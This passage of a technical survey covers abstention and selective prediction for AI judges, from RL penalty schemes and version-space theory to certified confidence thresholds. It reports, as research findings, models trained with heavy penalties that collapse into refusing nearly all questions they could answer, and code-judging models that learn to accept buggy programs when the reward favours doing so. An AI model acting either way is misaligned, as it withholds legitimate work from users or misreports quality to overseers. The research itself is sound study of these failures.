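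A designer who hasn't weighted false acceptances against false rejections can set separate error targets for acceptances and rejections, each with its own threshold. In the earlier example, 90 of the invented judge's 860 acceptances and 30 of its 140 rejections were wrong. Suppose the designer allows at most 1% of acceptances and 10% of rejections to be wrong. Applying the floor to each group separately means the judge must withhold at least 83 acceptances and 18 rejections. At best, every withheld verdict is wrong, and the remaining 899 include 7 false acceptances and 12 false rejections.

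Separate targets result in 101 abstentions and an overall risk of 2.1%, almost the same as under the single 2% target. But under the single target, all 17 remaining errors could have been false acceptances. Separate targets control false acceptances, which are the error that matters, but they need more labelled cases. The designer has to estimate a risk for each kind of verdict, and the smaller group may contain few examples.

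### Training a model with a penalty for errors

A designer can also try to build the threshold into the judge through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model with probability q of being right expects to earn

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

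by answering. This is positive only when q > λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 therefore implies answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 9 above 90%, and a penalty of 49 above 98%.

This is Chow's rule again, with a risk threshold of 1/(1 + λ), so it limits the risk of each verdict, not just the average. Under a penalty of 49, the archiving judge would decide only the 600 outcomes with a 1% risk, whereas a 2% target for average risk would let it decide 700. The calculation also assumes that training produces a model that maximises its expected score, but training often fails to do this.

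Stating the penalty in the prompt has worked poorly on its own. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even where they got more than 10% wrong.

Smaller models can abstain often even when the stated threshold has little effect on them, so a high abstention rate alone is not evidence of caution. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

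Some larger models do respond to the stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study of abstention, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's decisions depended on both the threshold and its own confidence. But a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of about 1.5 points in the threshold, whereas a model that followed the rule would weigh the two equally.

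### Whether training instils the threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty works better. Mohamadi and Li's group did this with logic puzzles and competition mathematics. On the mathematics problems, a model trained without a penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of problems.

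With λ = 10, 4.2% of the answers the model gave were wrong. Starting from a base risk of 11.4%, a perfect selector could have reached that error rate by abstaining on about 7.5% of problems, which is the abstention floor. The model abstained on more than four times as many. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 6%, and the floor was about 5%. The comparison is rough because each penalty produced a different model, but it suggests that only the first few errors were easy to isolate.

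A designer might prefer one model that takes the penalty from the prompt, so that users can change the penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace earlier failures of this kind to a detail of GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. After the division, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 100. The size of the penalty survives only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare.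 (The failed single model of Mohamadi and colleagues must have another explanation if it used the variant without this division, as their puzzle experiments did.)

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. Their 4-billion-parameter model then learned to abstain more as the target rose, from about 19% of questions at a target accuracy of 10% to 49% at a target of 90%. But its accuracy at the 90% target, averaged over eight benchmarks, was only about 81%. When the researchers pooled all the questions, a 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of obscure facts, it fell short by 36.8 points.

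### When a penalty teaches the model to refuse everything

Heavy penalties can also make a model abstain on everything, as the model trained with λ = 20 ended up doing in the logic-puzzle experiment. The model trained with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but its abstention rate on them fell to 10% by step 300.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ), answering every question loses points, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. If the model uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer hard and easy questions, the push on hard questions also affects easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, it has almost no successful answers to learn from. Training usually includes a term that pulls the model back towards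 its original behaviour, but that pull weakens by the same factor. The average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to show progress.

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 500 questions it answered well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The probability of answering fell just as fast in a 7-billion-parameter model and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

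The critical penalty is therefore roughly the one at which answering everything breaks even. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, checked this with a model that was right on 70.1% of school mathematics problems before training, for which the break-even penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In both runs with a penalty near 9, the model collapsed into abstaining. In a run with a penalty near 3, it kept answering, even though answering everything had a negative average score at first. Bottman and Oblomkov explain such cases by noting that training also makes the model more accurate, and if accuracy rises fast enough, answering becomes worthwhile before the model stops doing it.

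Their experiments with code are closer to goal judgment. Two models had to judge whether a program was correct or buggy, with no option to abstain. A verdict of "correct" always earned a fixed reward, and a verdict of "buggy" earned a larger one if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. When the expected reward for finding a bug was slightly below the fixed reward, both models learned to accept buggy programs. When it was twice the fixed reward, they recognised about as many correct programs as before training. When it was three times the fixed reward, they caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct ones. A designer who raises the reward for catching failures should therefore keep measuring false rejections too.

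### Training the score and setting the threshold afterwards

Other changes to the reward are meant to make abstention more selective. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from λ = 1 and makes abstaining more attractive on questions where most of the model's sampled answers are wrong, and less attractive where most are right. This strengthens the training signal, but it doesn't give the designer a stricter threshold, because answering and abstaining still break even at a 50% chance of being right. The method beat the unmodified penalty on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

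In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the confidence ranking directly. The model always answers and states its confidence. It receives a reward for a correct answer or an equal penalty for a wrong one, and the size of either grows with the answer's confidence rank. An error ranked above 90% of the other answers is penalized more than three times as much as one ranked in the middle. This method gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for calibration, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. Because training doesn't set a confidence threshold for abstaining, the designer can choose one later.

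Che and colleagues recommend the same separation to fix the collapse. They reward the model for correct answers and for accurate confidence reports, and let it abstain only once it is in use. If the reward for correctness is too small, the model can gain by getting hard questions wrong and accurately reporting low confidence. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run.

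Terven and colleagues also found that a separate selector helped more than training the answering model. Their four versions of reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, though each used only 504 questions. But how well an external threshold works depends on the cases used to set it. Moon calibrated one on a set of trivia questions and applied it to questions from another dataset. At a required confidence of 75%, the threshold scored worse than telling the models to answer or reply "I abstain".

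## Abstaining where the surviving interpretations disagree

The thresholds in the previous section depend on a confidence score, and a judge that has misread its instructions can be confident and wrong. The rule behind perfect learning, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call the consistent selective strategy, doesn't need a score. The judge decides only when all the interpretations that fit its examples agree, and otherwise abstains.

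### Deciding only when every interpretation agrees

An interpretation here is a rule that gives a verdict on every possible outcome. The designer chooses a class of interpretations for the judge to consider and collects labelled examples. The judge then works as follows:

1. It discards every interpretation that gives the wrong verdict on any example. The interpretations that remain form the version space.
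2. When a new outcome arrives, it compares the verdicts of all the remaining interpretations.
3. If they all give the same verdict, the judge gives that verdict.
4. If any two of them differ, the judge abstains. The outcomes on which they differ make up the disagreement region.

In the archiving example, suppose the class contains only two interpretations, "finished means all tasks closed" and "finished means signed off". Both fit the twenty archived projects, so both stay in the version space. They agree on a new project that has all tasks closed and is signed off, so the judge accepts it. They disagree on the project that has all tasks closed but no sign-off, so the judge abstains and asks the user. If she answers that the project should have stayed where it was, only the sign-off rule remains, and the judge can decide every later case.

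This judge makes no errors, assuming realizability, which means that the correct interpretation is in the class and every example carries that interpretation's verdict. Step 1 then never discards the correct interpretation, so when all the surviving interpretations agree, their verdict is right.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other error-free rule covers more cases. Suppose another rule gives a verdict on a case where two surviving interpretations disagree. The verdict must contradict one of them, but that interpretation fits all the examples, so it could be the correct one. If it were, the judge would have seen the same examples and the rule would have given the same verdict, which would be wrong. The rule therefore isn't error-free.

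This optimality is relative to rules that are certain to make no errors whichever interpretation in the class is correct. A designer who thinks "closed on a weekday" is a thousand times less plausible than "signed off" could let the judge ignore the weekday interpretation and decide more cases. The judge would usually be right, but the proof would no longer hold.

### How coverage grows with the number of examples

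For a finite class of N interpretations and m random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\frac{1}{m}\left(N\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With twenty candidate interpretations and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 92% with 200 examples but only 16% with twenty. With a thousand interpretations, guaranteeing 90% coverage takes about 7,000 examples. For some sets of interpretations and mixes of cases, no error-free rule can do much better than this bound.

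The number of examples needed grows in proportion to N, whereas for a learner that must always answer, it grows only with the logarithm of N. An ordinary learner uses just one surviving interpretation, so it doesn't matter much if each is slightly wrong. The error-free judge has to abstain wherever any survivor disagrees with the others, so small errors in different survivors can add up to many abstentions.

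The coverage bound, unlike the error proof, also requires the examples to be a random sample of the cases the judge will meet. The twenty archived projects are not such a sample, because the right verdict on all of them was "archive". Examples like these can never rule out the interpretation "archive everything", so a judge whose class of interpretations included it would make no errors but could never say that a project should have stayed where it was.

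An infinite class of interpretations can still give high coverage. Suppose the user wants to archive any project idle for longer than a cut-off she has in mind but hasn't stated, and the idle times of past projects are spread evenly over a year. Every possible cut-off is an interpretation, so there are infinitely many interpretations. Once the judge has m labelled projects, the surviving cut-offs all lie between the longest idle time she labelled "keep" and the shortest she labelled "archive". The disagreement region is the gap between those two times.

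We can find the expected size of the disagreement region by removing one project at random from m + 1 labelled projects. The remaining m leave the verdict on the removed project open only if it was one of the two next to the cut-off. The chance of that is at most 2/(m + 1). A new project is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so this is also the chance that it falls in the disagreement region. With 99 examples, the judge on average abstains on about 2% of cases and covers about 98%. A direct calculation shows that coverage is at least about 95% in 95% of samples.

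The other 97 examples could have been thrown away without changing the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the smallest set of examples that produces the same version space the version space compression set. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, point out that its size equals a quantity from the theory of teaching, the number of examples a teacher would have to pick from the sample to convey everything in it. Write n̂ for this size. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, uses the same argument of removing one example to show that for any class

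$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share of cases in the disagreement region}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat n_{m+1}]}{m+1}.$$

Hanneke also proves a version that holds with high probability and that a designer can calculate from the labelled sample, but it is much looser. For the cut-off with 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, it guarantees 87% coverage, although the expected coverage is 99.8%.

### The disagreement coefficient

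The compression set describes a particular sample. The disagreement coefficient instead describes how the class of interpretations and the mix of cases fit together. Take all the interpretations that differ from the correct one on at most a share r of cases. Each of them is nearly right, but they may be wrong in different places. Find the share of cases on which at least one of them dissents and divide it by r. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value of this ratio:

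$$\theta(r_0)=\sup_{r>r_0}\frac{P(\text{some interpretation within } r \text{ of the correct one dissents})}{r}.$$

Interpretations within r of the correct one place the cut-off up to r above or below its correct value. Together they disagree with the correct interpretation over a stretch of length 2r, so θ is 2. For a cut-off, this value is the same under any mix of cases.

The coefficient determines coverage because examples limit r. After m examples, every surviving interpretation probably differs from the correct one on at most roughly (d/m) ln(m/d) of the cases. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for the cut-off. The disagreement region is at most about θ times that share. If θ stays bounded as r shrinks, doubling the number of examples roughly halves the abstentions. If θ grows as fast as 1/r, its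 growth cancels the decrease in r, and more examples may not reduce abstentions at all.

*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) shows that, apart from logarithmic terms, the compression set size and the disagreement coefficient are always within a factor of the VC dimension of each other. A designer can therefore use whichever is easier to work out. The compression set size can be found from labelled examples alone, while the coefficient depends on the correct interpretation, which nobody knows in advance.

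### Abstentions as questions to the user

When a judge abstains and the user supplies the verdict, the judge gains an example. CAL, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, is an active learning algorithm, meaning that it chooses which cases to have labelled. It chooses them from the same disagreement region. Hanneke describes CAL's principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained."

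CAL has the user label each new case on which the surviving interpretations disagree, and skips the rest. The version space is the same as if she had labelled every case, because the surviving interpretations all give each skipped case the label she would have given it.

Heinzler (2025) shows in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that, with the cut-off, the chance of a question on the i-th case is at most 2/i. Counting the first case as one question and adding these chances for the rest gives at most about 14 expected questions in the first 1,000 cases. The next 1,000 would add one or two. This count again assumes random cases. If somebody could choose each project to fall inside the current gap, the agent would have to ask every time.

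Wiener and colleagues prove that the number of answers CAL needs is at least the size of the largest compression set seen so far, and exceeds it by at most logarithmic factors. Therefore, if an error-free judge has high coverage on a class, a user can also teach that class with few answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, formalized the link by turning any error-free selective classifier into an active learner while preserving fast rates.

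### When coverage stays at zero

For some common classes of interpretations, the error-free judge may never decide anything. Suppose each outcome is a point in the plane and each interpretation is a straight line, with "satisfied" on one side and "not satisfied" on the other. Suppose also that all the outcomes lie on a circle and the correct verdict on each is "satisfied". Any new point on the circle lies between two neighbouring examples, so a straight line can separate it from all the examples. That line fits the examples but rejects the new point. A line with the whole circle on its "satisfied" side also fits the examples, and it accepts the new point. Because these two interpretations disagree, the judge must abstain on every new point, however many examples it has seen.

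El-Yaniv and Wiener's own construction uses both verdicts. They place the outcomes on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, and the correct line runs between them. The surviving interpretations agree only inside two polygons, each with its corners at the examples on one arc. Each polygon touches its arc only at those corners, so a new outcome has zero probability of falling inside it. The class of lines has a VC dimension of only 3, so an ordinary learner can learn it easily.

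On the circle, any line that fits the 99 examples can cut off only points within a single gap between neighbouring examples. If the points are spread uniformly at random, the largest gap averages about 5% of the circle. A judge that picked any surviving line and always answered would average an error rate of at most about 5%, while the error-free judge answers no cases. The lines within r of the correct one cut off small arcs that together cover the whole circle, so the disagreement coefficient θ is 1/r.

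A small change to the class can remove the problem. If every line must pass through the centre of the circle, a line can no longer separate a single point from the rest, and θ falls to 2. Adding interpretations can also cause the problem. For example, the user might want to archive projects whose idle time falls between two cut-offs. If she has labelled every example "keep", a very narrow window around any new project's idle time still fits her labels, so the judge abstains on every new project. Coverage recovers only after she has labelled a project "archive".

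Hanneke and Yang's star number measures this weakness. It is the size of the largest set of cases where some interpretation has, for each case, a rival that disagrees with it on that case and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The star number is 2 for a single cut-off, but infinite for windows and for straight lines. Coverage is guaranteed to approach 100% for any mix of cases if the star number is finite, but depends on the mix if it is infinite.

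Outcomes are often distributed more favorably than on a circle. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that if the outcomes come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which has points in the middle as well as at the edges, coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the number of examples m grows. Their bound on the compression set grows like (log m)^d, where d is now the number of features. This growth is slow with two features, but with ten features and 1,000 examples the value is already about 250 million, so the bound gives no guarantee at that size.

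A designer who gives up the guarantee of no errors can get coverage even for lines on a circle. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) describes a learner that decides a case only if being wrong would remove a fixed amount of the remaining uncertainty, measured over small groups of past examples. The total uncertainty is limited, so the number of errors is too. For lines in the plane, the learner's errors plus its abstentions on randomly drawn cases grow roughly like T^(2/3) over T cases, so their share of all cases roughly halves each time T grows eightfold. The learner needs the correct verdict after every case, including the ones it decided, and few users would review an agent that closely.

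### Examples that contradict each other

A single bad label can break the strategy described so far. If the user misclicks once, step 1 may discard the correct interpretation. If two managers give conflicting labels, step 1 may discard every interpretation, though the designer can at least tell from the empty version space that an assumption has failed.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, deal with this by keeping interpretations that make somewhat more errors than the best fit. Their low-error selective strategy (LESS) first finds the interpretation with the fewest errors on the examples. It then keeps every interpretation whose error rate on the examples is at most 2σ higher, and decides only where all of those agree. With

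$$\sigma = 2\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)}{m}},$$

where d is again the VC dimension and e is the base of natural logarithms, the set that remains very probably includes the interpretation that would make the fewest errors over all cases. If everything in the set agrees, the judge's verdict matches the verdict of that best interpretation.

This guarantee does not rule out errors, because the judge repeats every mistake the best interpretation makes on the cases it decides. Abstaining might not lower the error rate either. Suppose the best interpretation is wrong on 8% of cases and the judge decides 80% of cases. If all the mistakes fall among the cases it decides, its selective risk is 10%.

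With more examples, LESS can also stop abstaining on contested cases even though the people labeling them still disagree. Suppose the project manager labels 60% of the unsigned projects and the account manager labels 40%. "All tasks closed" then fits the examples slightly better than "signed off". At first, both rules survive and the judge abstains. Once there are enough examples for the difference to exceed 2σ, the judge drops the sign-off rule and accepts every unsigned project, including those the account manager would have kept out of the archive.

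With noise, the guarantee also needs far more examples. In the idle-time example, suppose the cut-off is in the middle of the range and the user mislabels 10% of projects at random. With δ = 5%, the formula allows a slack of about 60 percentage points after 1,000 examples, so every cut-off survives and coverage is zero. Coverage is about 48% after 10,000 examples and about 94% after a million. Without noise, 99 examples gave 98% coverage. Conservative constants in the formula explain part of the difference. But the disagreement region also shrinks more slowly, at best like 1/√m instead of 1/m, so halving the abstentions takes four times as many examples.

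*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) improves the rate when the best interpretation is nearly perfect. Its version adjusts the slack to the number of errors on the examples. It also drops an assumption about the noise that LESS needs for its coverage bounds. That assumption can fail when several interpretations tie for best. With a bounded disagreement coefficient, the bound on abstentions falls quickly at first, then levels off at roughly the best interpretation's error rate times a logarithmic factor. If that error rate is 10%, adding examples won't bring the guaranteed abstention rate much below 10%.

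Noise also creates a computational barrier. Without it, a judge that uses linear classifiers can use two quick tests to check whether the survivors agree. It adds the new outcome to the examples as "satisfied" and checks whether any linear classifier still fits them all, then does the same with "not satisfied". If both labels fit, it abstains. With noise, it has to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is a hard optimisation problem. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces*, a 2025 paper on selecting cases for linear classifiers, notes that other selective methods with guarantees also rely on an oracle for this kind of problem.

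El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, replace the exact solution with a heuristic. They fit a model to the examples, then fit another that must give the opposite verdict on the new case, and compare the two models' errors on the examples. If the second model's error is only slightly higher, the examples don't settle the case and the judge should abstain. They tested this on six medical datasets, using support vector machines, which fit a linear boundary, and 100 training examples per run. On five of the six, the heuristic gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than distance from the boundary, a common confidence score. On one dataset, Pima, abstaining by distance never reduced the error rate below 8%, while the heuristic reduced it to zero as coverage fell. The proof doesn't cover the heuristic, because the fitted models only approximate the best ones.

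### Is the intended meaning in the class?

Rabanser and Papernot call realizability an idealised setting. For goal judgments, it is also an assumption that the examples can't confirm. Suppose the user counts a project as finished when the client has signed off and paid the invoice, but the judge considers only the task rule and the sign-off rule. All twenty example projects happened to be paid. When a closed, signed-off project with an unpaid invoice arrives, both rules accept it. The judge wrongly accepts it too, without warning, because the rules agree and the version space isn't empty. Nobody will find the error unless someone reviews the cases the judge decides. The tank story is the same kind of failure if the network considers only rules about brightness.

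A larger class is more likely to contain the intended meaning, but coverage falls as the class grows. In the extreme, the class contains every possible assignment of verdicts to outcomes, so it certainly contains the intended meaning. Reversing a surviving interpretation's verdict on any new outcome then gives another interpretation in the class that fits all the examples, so the judge abstains on every outcome it hasn't already seen.

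Most practical classes lie in between. Suppose every interpretation has the form "archive a project if it has all of these properties", and the correct one requires closed tasks and a signature. The agent also records 50 irrelevant properties, such as closing on a weekday, each of which independently holds for 90% of finished projects. After twenty examples of finished projects, about six irrelevant properties will have been present every time. A rule that also requires those six still fits the examples, so the judge abstains on any finished project that lacks one of them. Its coverage of finished projects is about 54%. With 500 irrelevant properties, coverage falls to about 0.2%. Examples of unfinished projects don't help, because the strictest rule already rejects those correctly.

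For classes like this one, an agent can avoid abstaining if only false acceptances matter. The Closure algorithm, which Hanneke analyses, accepts an outcome when every surviving interpretation accepts it and rejects everything else. Under realizability it never falsely accepts an outcome, and its rate of false rejections falls in proportion to 1/m. In the example with 50 irrelevant properties, it would initially reject 46% of the finished projects, so the agent would do a lot of unnecessary work, but it wouldn't archive a live project.

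A designer could also keep the class small by asking a language model to list plausible readings of the instructions, then discarding those that contradict the examples. With twenty readings, the earlier bound gives useful coverage after a couple of hundred labelled cases. A good language model would probably leave out the weekday rule and might well include the invoice rule. But the guarantee of no errors would hold only if the list contained the user's meaning, which no theorem ensures. Each reading also has to give a definite verdict on every outcome, and a reading like "finished means the client is happy" still requires someone to judge whether the client is happy.

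### What ensembles of neural networks approximate

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of examples. A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same examples from different random starting points. The judge abstains when the networks disagree. If every network fits the examples, the ensemble is a small sample of the version space.

If the networks disagree, the case is in the disagreement region, but it may still be there if they agree. Suppose one in ten of the surviving networks would classify some case differently from the rest. Even if training picked survivors at random, five networks would all agree about 59% of the time, and twenty would all agree about 12% of the time. But training tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so all five networks might classify tanks by brightness, and adding more networks wouldn't help much.

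An ensemble has higher coverage than the error-free judge. On the circle with 99 examples, five surviving lines can disagree in at most five of the gaps, so an ensemble of them would decide most cases, while the error-free judge decides none. The ensemble would usually be right, because each line is nearly right. This may explain why averaging five networks reduced the accuracy gap in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, even though no proof of error-free judgment applies to those networks.

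Some averaging methods do have a proven error bound. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe one by Freund and colleagues that averages the verdicts of every interpretation in the class and abstains when the average is close to a tie. Interpretations that make more errors on the examples get exponentially less weight. The chance of an error is at most about twice the error rate of the best interpretation, plus a term that shrinks with more examples. The bound requires averaging over the whole class, so it doesn't apply to five trained networks.

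Instead of relying on an ensemble to include a dissenting network by chance, the judge could train a network to fit all the examples while giving the opposite verdict on the new case, as in the heuristic for support vector machines. A large network can usually fit one more arbitrary label, so this search would nearly always succeed and the judge would abstain on nearly every case. An ensemble is useful because its networks cover so little of the version space that they can still agree. They can also all miss an interpretation that disagrees, so their agreement is only another confidence score, and a designer has to count its errors on labelled cases before relying on it.

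## Setting a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold can meet the target error rate on labelled cases and still exceed it on new ones. Suppose a designer tries every threshold on the archiving judge's 1,000 labelled outcomes and keeps the most lenient one whose observed error rate is at most 2%. That threshold accepts 700 outcomes, including 14 errors. But a judge with a true error rate of 2.5% would make 14 or fewer errors in 700 verdicts about a quarter of the time, and choosing the threshold because its error count was low enough makes such an underestimate more likely.

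Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this rule exceeds its target. In simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the chosen threshold had a true risk above the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With real scores from detectors of faulty machines and AI-generated images, the true risk was above the target in up to 68% of trials. A larger calibration set reduces the size of the excess, but exceeding the target is still not rare because the rule leaves no margin for sampling error. The methods in this section add a margin that is proven to be wide enough.

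### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the standard method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). It takes a finished judge, a confidence score, a target risk, a failure probability δ and a calibration set of m cases. It then works as follows:

1. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence.
2. It sets the number of search steps k to log₂ m, rounded up. For 1,000 cases, k is 10.
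3. It tries the threshold in the middle of the list, which accepts the more confident half of the cases.
4. It counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk, using a failure probability of δ/k.
5. If the bound is below the target, it tries a more lenient threshold, halfway through the part of the list still open in that direction. Otherwise it tries a stricter one.
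6. After k steps, it returns a threshold and the bound for it.

The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the judge made e errors on n accepted cases. The method looks for a risk b so high that a judge with that risk would make e errors or fewer only with probability δ′, the share of δ allotted to this step:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta'.$$

The solution is called the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For the archiving judge's 6 errors in 600 accepted cases and a δ′ of 5%, it is 1.96%, so a single test would just certify the 2% target. But the search makes ten tests, and each one adds a chance that a threshold passes by luck. SGR therefore allows each test a failure probability of only 0.5%, which keeps the total within 5%. The bound for the same 6 errors then rises to 2.59%, and the threshold fails. With twice as many outcomes and the same share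 of errors, the bound would be 2.02%, still above the target. With 2,500 outcomes, it would be about 1.9%, and the threshold would pass.

The search would never reach the threshold that accepts 600 cases. It starts with the 500 most confident cases, and if 5 of those are errors, the bound is 2.80%, which is above the target. It then tries the top 250, but the bound there is 2.10% even with no errors, which is still too high. Every later step accepts fewer cases, which makes the lowest possible bound even higher. SGR therefore certifies no threshold here, although the judge's true risk on the 600 is half the target.

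As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, which may have failed its test. A designer should instead keep the most lenient threshold that passed. The proof sketch also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although all but the first depend on earlier results. The guarantee still holds if the designer fixes a list of candidate thresholds beforehand and a stricter threshold never has a higher true risk. If a stricter threshold can have a higher true risk, the sketch doesn't establish that the failure probability stays below δ.

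Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with probability 99.9%, while the network answered 59% of the test images. The measured error rate was 1.9%. They used about 25,000 calibration images, far more cases than most designers of a goal judge will have. Researchers still use the algorithm. For example, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from their mass spectra.

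### How many correct verdicts a target needs

The smallest useful calibration set is one on which the judge makes no errors at all. The binomial equation then reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′, so certifying a target α takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta'}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

accepted cases. At 95% confidence, a 2% target needs 149 error-free verdicts and a 0.1% target needs 2,995. One error among them raises the first number to 236. If the designer splits δ over ten steps, the error-free requirements become 263 and 5,296. The agent's twenty archived projects, even if they were a random sample and the judge got all of them right, would certify only that its risk is below 13.9%.

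These figures depend on the exact binomial calculation. Many methods instead use a general inequality that also works for graded losses, such as the share of names a model failed to extract. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average loss and the number of cases. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variance, which is small when errors are rare.

| Bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound for 6 errors in 600 | Error-free verdicts to certify 2% | Error-free verdicts to certify 0.1% |
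|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoeffding | 6.0% | 3,745 | about 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.5% | 432 | 8,609 |
| Exact binomial | 1.96% | 149 | 2,995 |

A newer kind of bound uses a hypothetical gambler who bets, case by case, that the risk is below the target. The gambler gains money on each correct verdict and loses money on each error. If the risk were above the target, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times the starting stake. If the gambler does reach that amount, the designer can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the risk meets the target.

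Kotte compared this betting bound with Hoeffding's and Bernstein's on 716 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target of at most 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting bound 80. The other two bounds certified every configuration that Hoeffding's did. The betting bound helped most when labels were scarce. With only a tenth of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of configurations, while Bernstein's certified 1.9% and Hoeffding's 1.1%.

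The order changed at looser targets. At a target of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein certified fewer because its formula adds a fixed penalty that outweighs its advantage when the variance is high. But the choice of bound mattered much less than the judge. Almost nine in ten of the 716 configurations failed under all three bounds, mainly because the models' base risk was far above the target, which made the abstention floor high.

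Kotte's three bounds don't include the exact binomial bound, which can be used whenever a verdict is either right or wrong. Zhou and Wang did include it. With 200 cases and a true error rate of 10%, their average upper bound was 14.3% with the binomial, 15.6% with betting and 18.7% with Hoeffding. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, ranks betting ahead of the binomial. But Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the binomial bound is the tightest possible for a single threshold and right-or-wrong verdicts, so a designer of a goal judge has little reason to use another.

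### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The other way to save labels is to avoid splitting δ. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer if the true risk equalled the target. For 6 errors in 600 and a 2% target, it is 4.4%. This is the same binomial calculation that gives the 95% bound, so the p-value is below 5% exactly when that bound is below 2%.

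The simplest version, called a Bonferroni correction, lists N thresholds in advance and passes those with a p-value of at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes meets the target, so the designer can pick the one with the highest coverage. But with 1,000 thresholds, even an error-free judge needs 491 accepted cases to certify an error rate of at most 2%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The designer orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to lenient, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold whose risk is too high only if it passes the first such threshold in the list, which happens with probability at most δ, however long the list is.

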